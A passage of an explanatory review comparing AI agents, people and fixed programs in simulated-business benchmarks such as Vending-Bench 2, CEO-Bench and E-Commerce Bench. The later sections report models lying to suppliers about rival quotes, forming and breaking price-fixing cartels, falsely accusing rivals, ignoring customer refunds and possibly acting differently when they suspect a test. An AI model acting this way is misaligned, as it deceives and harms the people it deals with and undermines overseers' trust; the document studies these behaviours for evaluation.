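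- **Losing track of the date.** On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max recorded day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days left.

People kept changing what they sold. Their average listing was in higher demand than 56% of the catalogue in June, and over 80% of it in December and January. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products, and went back to cheaper, faster-selling ones when those disappointed. When a popular product drew too many complaints, they replaced it with a similar one, which kept the customers and got rid of the bad supplier. Some agents also replaced faulty products, but none combined this with a wide product range and a year of steady attention as successfully as people did.

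Averaged over the eight models, final net assets were 53% higher with the Hermes scaffold than with the minimal loop, rising from RMB 23,240, slightly below the rule-based program, to RMB 35,630. Qwen3.7-Max nearly tripled its result, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 11.5%, and Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse. Without Qwen3.7-Max, whose Hermes results had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean between runs, the average gain is 36%. A better scaffold could probably narrow the gap with people further, although even the largest improvement left most of it in place.

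People may also have done better because they had five days, with time to rest and think about the shop between sessions, and because they worked hard, making about 1,660 tool calls a day. The minimal loop, by contrast, cut the agent's record to its last 30,000 tokens whenever it reached 160,000, after reminding the agent to save what mattered. Shi and colleagues don't report how many hours people worked or what they were paid, so it is difficult to tell how typical this effort was.

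### A lending company and a football club

People also finished well ahead of the best model in a simulation of corporate finance, though by a smaller margin than in MerchantBench. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) puts players in charge of a consumer lending company's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million. Each month the player either closes the books to get accurate accounts, asks for new capital, or does nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, and a downturn hits the company around months 40 to 60. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is five times the last year's revenue, plus cash, minus $5,000 for each use of an information tool.

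Two senior finance professionals both survived and averaged $152.2 million. The best of eleven models, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs and averaged $78.8 million. Across all models, 16% of runs survived. The models averaged $16.9 million, but the "Average" row in the results table is $28.2 million because it includes the two people.

The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and raised money early. Many agents hardly acted, and GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months. A fixed program that closed the books every month and raised money in the first year might also have beaten every model, but Han and colleagues list no rule-based baseline.

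Because there were only two people, their individual results can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Two numbers with mean m and standard deviation s must be m + s/√2 and m − s/√2. The scores have a standard deviation of $29.6 million, so one person finished with about $173 million and the other with about $131 million. Borrowing averaged $76.0 million with a standard deviation of $107.4 million, so one person borrowed about $152 million and the other almost nothing. Both beat the best model's average, but two people with such different strategies are weak evidence of how finance professionals in general would play.

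The professionals may also have had an advantage, because they may have been the two experts who had checked the simulator's accounts. Both pairs had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience. If they were the same people, they had seen how the company's finances develop before they started.

Agents easily beat first-time human players in a football simulation. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has players manage a club for 20 seasons, with 26 tools and roughly 340 to 400 decision points. Players buy and sell footballers whose true ability they can only estimate, negotiate contracts, invest in young players and answer to a board that can fire them. All 15 models completed all 20 seasons in each of three runs. Four of the six people failed before the end, and the best finished at the bottom of the ranking of models.

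If a club fails early, a positive score is multiplied by 0.8 × (t/T)^1.5, where t is the time played and T is the full 20 years. A club that fails halfway keeps about 28% of its points. Anyone who quits gets the same penalty, so the score alone doesn't show whether a person lost interest or went bankrupt.

The football result doesn't show that agents have overtaken people at running businesses in general. As in MerchantBench, the human players were beginners with one attempt at a complicated game. The design may also have helped the agents. An agent starts a new conversation for each decision and sees a summary of the club and its own notes, so it never has to work through a long record like the one that builds up in MerchantBench. The models also differed, and the top one, Claude Fable 5, wasn't in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

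### People and agents deciding how much to order

The largest group of people, 69 in a classroom, played a much narrower game in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Each player sells one product and decides each period how many units to order. Deliveries can arrive late or never, customers who find the shelf empty are lost, and leftover stock costs money. The demand came from the clothing retailer H&M's real sales. The score is profit as a share of what the player would earn by serving every customer with no stock left over, which nobody could achieve in practice.

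Every player had help, and those without a language model saw the order recommended by a standard inventory formula, which estimates demand from past sales and orders enough to reach a target stock level. Baek and colleagues assigned each person three games at random, one under each of three arrangements, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They also ran the formula and the language model on the same games without people.

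| Who decides the order | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, with the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, with a person's advice every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

In the closest comparison between a person and an agent, people scored 0.466 and the agent scored 0.482. The agent's score falls within the 95% confidence interval for people, 0.441 to 0.491, so this is a tie. The people had help from formulas. Baek and colleagues treat 0.466 as the score of a human alone because companies already use such formulas, but it doesn't measure how well people would do unaided.

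People who saw the model's recommendation and kept the final decision did best, and their improvement over the model alone is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the group would also beat both the model and the average person working alone if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. In that case, no individual would do better than the best that they or the model could have done separately.

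Baek and colleagues tested for this by comparing the distributions of scores. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or lower even if each could keep the better of their own result and the model's. If only 40% of those working with the model score that low, at least 30% must have gained from working together. Using the cut-off score that gave the largest difference, they found that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of players gained in the three games. The confidence intervals are wide, and the lowest extends down to 12%.

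Much of the improvement came from noticing things that the formula didn't account for. When an order never arrived, the formula still counted it as on its way, so its recommended order was too small. The model sometimes followed that recommendation, and people overruled it.

With 69 people, Baek and colleagues could detect differences of a few hundredths, but their task was simpler, with one number to choose per period. Some people still ran out of time, so the group played 187 of a possible 207 games.

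### What a few participants can show

One good human run is enough to show that a higher score is possible. In MerchantBench, at least one of the three beginners earned several times the best agent's average of RMB 59,460, using information that the agents also had. If two of the beginners had only matched that average, the third would have needed about RMB 534,000, nine times as much, to produce the published mean.

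Testing only a few people can't show whether humans or agents perform better when their results are close. In Vending-Bench, the one person finished behind some of the five Sonnet runs and ahead of at least the two that ended without a gain. If people and Sonnet were equally good, the person would be equally likely to finish in any of the six places. A middle place is therefore consistent with people being equally good, somewhat better or somewhat worse. The EcoGym comparison, in which Claude's single run was 12% above the human average, is similarly inconclusive.

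Small groups give especially poor estimates of how often people fail. Even if half of all beginners went bankrupt, all three members of a group would survive one time in eight, and both members of a pair one time in four. The single survivor in Vending-Bench therefore doesn't show that people rarely go bankrupt. In the football simulation, four of six players failed, so people do often go bankrupt in at least one simulated business.

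## Simulated businesses compared with estimates and fixed rules

Hiring people to run a simulated business for a year or more is expensive, so some benchmarks report no human result. Vending-Bench 2 uses an estimate of good human play. CEO-Bench, a simulated software company, uses a fixed program and an upper bound. The estimate indicates how much room agents have to improve, the program indicates whether simple, consistent play would do as well, and the bound gives a rough scale for possible profit. The designers knew the hidden rules of their simulations when they worked out all three.

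### A harder vending machine

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, the business works much as it did in the first version, but now some suppliers try to exploit the buyer, deliveries can arrive late or never, and customers can demand refunds.

Every Vending-Bench 2 run lasts a full simulated year, whereas runs in the first version varied in length. An agent outputs 60 to 100 million tokens over the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. A model's score is its average over five runs.

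### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs estimated what a good human strategy would earn. The imagined player finds the most profitable products, buys them at half price, and spends 60 days collecting sales data to work out the best layout for the machine. From then on the player earns $206 a day for 302 days:

$206 × 302 = $62,212

Adding the $500 starting money gives about $63,000. Andon Labs does not report that any person has earned this much.

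The estimate assumes the player makes no profit for the first 63 days, which is cautious, but its other assumptions are more generous. If the machine still has twelve slots, $206 a day is about $17 per slot. The drink in the earlier example earned $6 a day and would earn $9 if the cans cost half as much. Twelve products like that would earn $108 a day, so to reach $206 the player has to find and stock products almost twice as profitable.

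The supplier's discount also has a large effect on profit. If an item sells for $3 and normally costs $1.50, buying it at half the usual cost raises the profit per item from $1.50 to $2.25. Some players will bargain better than others, sometimes dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price.

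Sixty days of data may also be too little to find the best layout, because sales vary with the season. The player would have to keep adjusting the machine for the rest of the year. Finally, the estimate is based on the player earning the full $206 every day, although Andon Labs redesigned the simulation to include failed deliveries and refunds.

The table recalculates the estimate with less favourable assumptions, using the $3 item for the effect of losing the discount.

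| Assumptions | Profit a day | Days at that rate | Profit over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' estimate | $206 | 302 | $62,200 |
| Twice as long to find the best layout | $206 | 239 | $49,200 |
| No discount from suppliers | $137 | 302 | $41,500 |
| No discount and twice as long | $137 | 239 | $32,800 |
| The same, with a third of daily profit lost to shortages, late deliveries and refunds | $92 | 239 | $21,900 |

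The only person known to have played the first version gained about $5 a day, a fortieth of $206. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the person played for only 67 days, almost exactly as long as the period in which the estimated player earns nothing. The result is therefore very little evidence of what someone could earn after learning the business. The rules also differ. The person's result included unsold stock, which the second version ignores, and the person faced none of the second version's dishonest suppliers. To test the estimate, someone who doesn't know the hidden demand figures would have to play the full year.

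### One agent alone, and several in competition

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports average scores of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4 in spring 2026. The newer Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 on Andon Labs' leaderboard. Sonnet 4.6 gained about $6,700 over the year, or $18 a day. The lowest estimate in the table is more than three times as high, so agents had a lot of room to improve even if the estimate is far off.

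How agents compare with people is much less certain. Sonnet 4.6 reached 11% of the $63,000, but a person who kept gaining $5.14 a day for a year would finish with about $2,400, a third of Sonnet 4.6's balance. The $63,000 and the $2,400 are both extrapolations, the first from an ideal strategy and the second from a beginner's first weeks. Summaries of the benchmark often omit this uncertainty. Epoch AI writes that top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance", and *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* calls the $63,000 a "human baseline", although it comes from a calculation.

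Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate rival machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on one such competition, in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure is not comparable with the $63,000 or with the scores of agents playing alone, because an agent's income in the Arena depends on its rivals' prices and any deals it makes with them, and the machines in this competition stood on a busy San Francisco street.

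### A software company run for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, and it can take any number of steps each simulated week. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development, pays for computing capacity and support, and negotiates with large business customers. The score is the cash left after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

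Customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and a minimum acceptable quality that rises with the price. Someone might accept a mediocre product at $12 a month but want a much better one at $25. At each renewal, the customer chooses the plan that most exceeds their requirement, or cancels if none meets it. The agent can't see budgets or requirements and has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and social media posts.

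Investment pays off slowly, and competitors copy part of it. When the company improves its product for everyone, competitors raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement in the standard version. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Costs start immediately, while income arrives only on billing dates. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million.

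Fixed formulas decide most of what happens in the simulated startup. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* explains that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, where a supplier played by a language model can reward unrealistic promises.

The table gives selected results from the revised version of July 2026, which covers 16 models with three runs each.

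| Player | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | none reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more than their starting $1 million. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and four models went bankrupt every time. The results table does not include a company that does nothing. Such a company would lose only its fixed running costs, so it might have beaten most of the models.

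### The program that beat every agent

Chen and colleagues included the rule-based program as a comparison that needs no language model. It charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for three plans and sells to a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group, $200 a day on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. Support spending rises with the number of customers. Once a week the program moves computing capacity by at most one level, towards the cheapest level that leaves some capacity spare. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising.

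The best agent run earned about 80% as much as this program. Fable 5 could change its plans every week and use negotiation, market research, promotions and social media, none of which the program uses. The fixed program in MerchantBench beat only some of the agents, while the one in CEO-Bench beat every model. The CEO-Bench result is good evidence that steady investment in one well-chosen group would have earned more than anything the agents did.

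But the program has advantages over the agents. It picks the best advertising channel for its customer group by reading a table inside the simulator, while agents have to work out the best channel from past results. Choosing at random would put 20% of their advertising on the right channel. The program also spends 97% of its development money on one group, and the simulator happens to reward this kind of targeting because rivals copy it less. Fable 5 came closest to this policy, spending 88% of its development money on targeted work, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs.

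Chen and colleagues also tuned the program. They ran 24 versions for the full 500 days, combining two sets of prices, two target groups, three spending levels and two cash limits, and reported the best result. An agent gets no practice years, so a fairer comparison would tune the program on some simulated markets and test it on others. The program could also start by splitting its advertising evenly across the channels, then keep the one that worked best. If it still beat the agents, that would show that a simple strategy was available to a player who did not know the simulator's hidden rules.

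### The $2.2 billion upper bound

Chen and colleagues say they use the upper bound only to gauge how far scores could still rise. They start by assuming that the company signs up every possible customer in all 26 groups at the highest price each group will bear, and that these customers stay through 16 monthly billing dates. That yields $6.69 billion in revenue. Running costs come to $2.16 billion, of which computing accounts for $1.55 billion. After adding the starting $1 million, the company ends with about $4.53 billion. Chen and colleagues then multiply this by 0.49 to allow for slow negotiations, delays in finding customers and cancellations caused by support problems:

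$4.53 billion × 0.49 ≈ $2.2 billion

Despite its name, this figure is a guess at what is realistic rather than a strict limit, because it is a maximum discounted for practical difficulties. A different discount would have given a very different result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the figure optimal or demonstrated a strategy that reaches it.

The calculation also ignores whether the company could pay its bills. It assumes the company starts all ten levels of research project on the first day, which would cost $9.2 million, when it has only $1 million. Spending would average more than $4 million a day over the 500 days. A real player would have to grow gradually and would miss much of the early revenue, so the true maximum for a company that starts with $1 million could be far below $2.2 billion.

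Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of the bound and the program 0.7%. These percentages are a poor measure of how well either one played, but the bound does show why both are so low. About 71% of the bound's revenue comes from business customers, whom the program never approaches. An agent could earn ten times as much as Fable 5 and still reach only 6% of the bound, so higher scores alone would not exhaust the benchmark soon unless the estimate is wrong by a very large factor.

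### Ranking by the best of three runs

Chen and colleagues rank each model by its best run, or by its longest-lasting run if all of them end in bankruptcy. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can sometimes do, but it overstates what a user should expect from a single attempt. An agent that makes $11 million one time in three and otherwise goes bankrupt would have a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs, and one success would rank it near the top.

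GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If bankruptcies count as zero, its average is $3.8 million. Fable 5 went bankrupt once and survived twice, earning $12.6 million in its best run. Its other surviving run earned between nothing and that amount, so its average on the same basis is between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. That is 27% to 53% of the program's score, compared with 80% for its best run. Qwen 3.7 Max survived every run but never earned a profit. Chen and colleagues report bankruptcies and average survival alongside the best runs, so readers can see some of this variation.

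All three runs used the same random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random events in a simulation. This makes the comparison between models fairer because they face the same market, although their decisions can still lead to different events. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that the model's own behaviour can vary enough to make the difference between a large profit and bankruptcy. But results from one seed can't show how an agent would do in a market with different competitors or a recession at another time. The program's results have the same limitation, since Chen and colleagues chose its settings using this seed.

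Repeated runs are expensive, which may explain why there are so few. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, and Opus 4.8's cost $348. At $265 per run, ten Fable 5 runs on each of five seeds would cost roughly $13,000.

### Results that changed within weeks

In the first version of the results, from June 2026, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all beat the program. According to The Decoder, their best runs ended with $47.15 million, $27.8 million and $21.3 million, respectively. In the July version, their best runs ended with $12.63 million, $2.40 million and about $33,000, and none of them beat the program.

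Bad luck is unlikely to explain such a large fall in all three models' scores. The simulator, the scaffold or the models' settings probably changed. The program scored $15.76 million in both versions, so the simulator probably did not become harder, assuming Chen and colleagues ran the program again. If only the scaffold or settings changed, the reversal shows how sensitive the comparison is to them. Citations of CEO-Bench are ambiguous unless they give the version.

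Chen and colleagues disclose that one of the three runs behind Fable 5's June result stopped because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 instead. The $47.15 million therefore came from both models, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Changing the scaffold and the length

Chen and colleagues wrote their own minimal scaffold, which gives the agent a command line and tools for reading and editing files. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold deletes the record of earlier actions and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent maintains. They built it because two open-source scaffolds did not manage the record reliably over 500 days.

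Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex respectively. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that these products' instructions, written for software development, discourage the constant activity that running a company requires. In MerchantBench, the richer scaffold usually raised earnings, so extra features do not consistently raise or lower them.

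In a separate test, Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the new deadline. No model in the July version finished with more than its starting cash. The researchers conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

That conclusion also needs a comparison figure. A company that starts without customers has to spend money before it earns any, and 50 days leave little time to recover it. In the upper-bound calculation, the first billing date is day 30, so a 50-day run would include only one of the 16 payments. A profit seems possible, because The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made one over 50 days in the June version. But the program's score of $15.76 million is for 500 days, and its heavy early spending might lose money over 50. A separate search for the best 50-day rule would show whether the agents played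 badly or the task left them almost no room to earn a profit.

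## Whether simulated profit measures the ability to run a business

An agent that reached Andon Labs' $63,000 estimate in Vending-Bench 2 might still fail at running a real vending machine. Its profit might come from a quirk of the simulator, or from lies that real suppliers would eventually discover. A benchmark's validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Much of the criticism of the validity of simulated profit comes from designers of rival simulators, who have an interest in finding faults but also know where faults are likely to be.

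### Suppliers that an agent can talk round

In Vending-Bench 2, a language model plays each supplier. Fan and colleagues object that the model's replies vary by chance, so the same bargaining can end in a different price in the next run. They also object that an eloquent agent may persuade the supplier to sell below its own minimum price. The benchmark then partly measures skill at manipulating another language model.

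Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 got a lower price by lying to a supplier. It was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received, and the new supplier matched that price. For an agent selling ten sodas a day, the 35-cent difference comes to about $1,280 a year, while Opus 5.5's average final balance was $9,235. The example doesn't prove that the simulated supplier was unrealistic, because a real wholesaler might also have believed the claim, though it could have asked for an invoice.

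Andon Labs introduced tougher suppliers in the second version, which makes discounts harder to get, but a language model still determines when suppliers give them.

In E-Commerce Bench, a fixed program decides every price, and a language model only writes the supplier's messages. In an example from Fan and colleagues, customers can buy a product elsewhere for ¥199.75. The supplier opens at ¥149.81 and will never go below ¥101.27, a figure the agent can't see. The program adjusts its concessions to how the agent bargains, making smaller ones if the agent raises its offers quickly. A sale goes through only at the program's current offer, so a mistake by the language model can't get the agent a lower price.

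This program sets prices using only the offers, acceptances and refusals in the agent's messages. This keeps agents from getting a better price by inventing rival quotes, but it also gives them no benefit from citing genuine ones, which is a legitimate skill and a normal practice in real purchasing.

An agent can also profit from quirks in the formula that generates customer demand. In some of E-Commerce Bench's product categories, sales fall when the shop charges less than the market's reference price, because the formula reduces demand as much for a price 10% below the reference as for one 10% above it. An experienced shopkeeper would expect a discount to raise sales there and would lose money, which could lower the human baseline. An agent with no such expectation might do better by testing prices.

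Fan and colleagues hide the demand figures from the agent. They also give promotions fictional names so that a model can't set prices from what it remembers of China's real shopping festivals. But the code is public and the list of dishonest suppliers is the same in every run, so a future model could learn the answers during training. Equations also can't cover everything customers do. In Latent Space's interview *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders discuss why real people are "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning unlike what the agents are used to.

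### Profit from lies and price-fixing

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that only its year-end bank balance counts. In the Arena version, rival agents email each other under human names. They know the others are AI systems, but not which ones. They can report each other to management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

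Andon Labs found in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 initiated all the price-fixing in five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate internal simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could control the supply. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

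Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 then competed in July. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken it first.

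Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements in those games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also invented competitors' quotes and ignored refund requests. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655.

GPT-5.6 Sol still won the July round. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times mistakenly reported $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that figure as the model's average when playing alone.

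The refunds made little difference to the scores. If Opus 5 had paid as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have lost about $108 per game, less than 2% of its balance. Lies to suppliers could be worth more, because a lower price applies to every later order.

The evidence on whether misconduct raises profit overall is mixed. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average when playing alone, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. The lab counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model the lab caught lying to suppliers, came second with $14,428. Opus 5.5 kept lying to suppliers but rejected collusion about thirty times, and it earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, which earned much less than earlier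 Claude models.

These models differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores can't show how much any of them profited from misconduct. A better test would be to run one model with and without a written ban on false claims and price-fixing, then compare the profits.

When comparing an agent with people, it matters whether people would do the same things to make money. Suppose the agent in the stationery shop made $800 of its $5,000 through invented quotes and $400 by ignoring refunds it owed, while the person who made $6,000 did neither. The agent's score is 83% of the person's, but it would be 63% without that $1,200. A real firm that did these things might also pay fines and lose customers.

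People may not hold back, however, because they also know that the suppliers are imaginary, and bluffing is normal in many games. For a fair comparison, researchers could give people and agents the same written rules of conduct, check their messages, and subtract any money made by breaking the rules. Andon Labs' $63,000 estimate doesn't help here, because it doesn't specify how honestly the player bargains.

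### What a final balance leaves out

Fan and colleagues designed E-Commerce Bench to measure several skills as well as profit. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops through a simulated 2026, choosing from 6,886 products and 576 suppliers. Most actions take simulated time. For example, a message to suppliers takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour day.

The agent pays suppliers immediately, but the platform holds customers' money for nine days after the goods ship. The agent must then transfer the money to its bank account before spending it. The run ends if the account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row. The final score counts money in the bank, in the platform's wallet and on hold, but not unsold stock.

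Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are dishonest. Some charge inflated prices, while others deliver only 60% to 70% of an order or send defective goods. Fan and colleagues tested 18 models with five runs each. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Mean final assets | Share of bargaining range won | Spending that went to dishonest suppliers | Largest fall from peak assets | Repeat-order ratio | Bankrupt runs |
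|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 67% | 18.5% | 28% | 1.22 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 77% | 3.5% | 14% | 1.57 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 70% | 16.6% | 59% | 1.04 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 71% | 6.1% | 24% | 0.83 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 81% | 0.1% | 19% | 1.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 63% | 20.1% | 98% | 1.86 | 4 of 5 |

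The bargaining range runs from the market's reference price down to the supplier's minimum. In the earlier example it is ¥199.75 − ¥101.27 = ¥98.48, and an agent that paid ¥120 would win 81% of it. An agent that accepts the opening price wins about half.

The repeat-order ratio measures how much more an agent pays than the best price it has already won when it buys the same item from the same supplier again. Fan and colleagues divide this overpayment by the overpayment that the same prices would produce in random order. A ratio below 1 means the agent keeps or improves on good prices, and only two of the 18 models scored below 1.

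GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money 14 times but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. About 26% of the suppliers are dishonest, so an agent that chose suppliers at random and spent equally on each would send about 26% of its money to dishonest ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did only moderately better. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided fraud almost completely and bargained best, but it came eighth on profit.

Fraud costs an agent little in this simulation. An inflated minimum price can be up to about 1.5 times the honest one. In the example, the inflated price is about ¥152, and the agent can still resell the item for ¥199.75. A short delivery also leaves the agent most of the goods to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor purchasing would be a much more serious fault in a business where one bad delivery could injure a customer. The final balance weights each skill by its importance under the simulator's rules, which may differ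 from its importance in a real business.

The ranking on fraud is uncertain. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of the share lost to fraud was larger than the average, because a few orders accounted for most of the losses. The gap between 0.1% and 18.5% probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but the gap between 13th and 16th place is only weak evidence of one.

Averages can also hide how often an agent fails. GPT-5.5's mean of ¥702,000 ranks third, although it went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before it had received any money from sales. If those runs ended near zero, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, so the mean is not typical of either group. Across all agents, ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, and agents began 177 days overdrawn. On 66 of those days, the platform's wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, but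 the agent had not transferred the money.

Fan and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the lowest repeat-order ratio and the highest profit among the open-weight models. Other researchers can check this result because the benchmark's code is public. All 90 runs used AI models, so the study can't show whether people who earned as much as GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same weaknesses.

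### Different simulators, different rankings

If simulated profit measured a general ability to run a business, the same models should do well in every simulator. The table compares four models in three simulators. The scores are averages of five runs for the first two simulators and the best of three runs for CEO-Bench.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | E-Commerce Bench | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
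| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ¥259,000 | less than $1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ¥1,431,000 | $11.31 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ¥702,000 | $0.03 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | ¥805,000 | $12.63 million |

Opus 4.7 earned almost twice as much as Fable 5 in Vending-Bench 2, but Fable 5 earned three times as much as Opus 4.7 in E-Commerce Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored $8,018 in Vending-Bench 2 and ¥258,000 in E-Commerce Bench, and GLM-5.2 scored $8,314 and ¥301,000. Across the six models with scores in both simulations, the rank correlation is −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Six models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but the result doesn't suggest that the simulations measure a shared ability.

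GPT-5.6 Sol is more consistent than the other models. It ranks first or second in every column, and it also ranked first with one of the two scaffolds in MerchantBench. Qwen3.7-Max had the best overall result in MerchantBench but ranked only 13th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench.

The disagreement may come partly from the skills that each simulation requires. Andon Labs reports that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Opus 4.7, the best bargainer in E-Commerce Bench, also did well in Vending-Bench 2. E-Commerce Bench has four shops to fill and thousands of products, so an agent can earn more by doing more. GPT-5.6 Sol made 3,668 tool calls per run there, compared with 1,023 for Opus 4.7.

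Results also depend on how much reasoning a model does before it acts, which many models let the user choose. GLM-5.2 averaged ¥301,000 in E-Commerce Bench on its "high" setting and ¥115,000 on "max". Andon Labs similarly found that Opus 4.8 did much better in Vending-Bench 2 on "high" than on "max". Two simulators could therefore give conflicting results for the same model if they ran it on different settings, even if they required the same skills.

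Because of this disagreement, a result such as "27% of the human mean" applies only to the simulator that produced it. People's results might also vary between simulators, but no study has had the same people run several of them.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that believes it is in a simulation may treat customers differently from one that believes it is running a real shop. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it as "market stabilization".

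Such remarks show that the model had the thought, but not that it would have behaved better in a real shop. Opus 5's stated reason for ignoring refund requests was instead that doing so saved money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. That reasoning could apply equally well to a real business with weak supervision.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, who thinks models have gone from being confused to having "a pretty good grasp on their situation". If so, newer models will suspect more often that they are being tested, and older results will be less informative about them.

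According to Inc. Russia, the designers accept that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the examples are too anecdotal to rank the models' trustworthiness with confidence. But Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to ignore the results. People usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but Petersson argues that nobody has shown that current models do.

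An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might also behave better than it would in a real shop, if it expects someone to read its messages. Andon Labs speculates along these lines that the misconduct Fable 5 refused, such as insurance fraud, may be easier to detect than the quiet price-fixing it took part in. An experiment could test this effect by giving the same model the same year twice, once labelled as a simulation and once presented as a real business, though the model might not believe the second label.

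### What simulations do well

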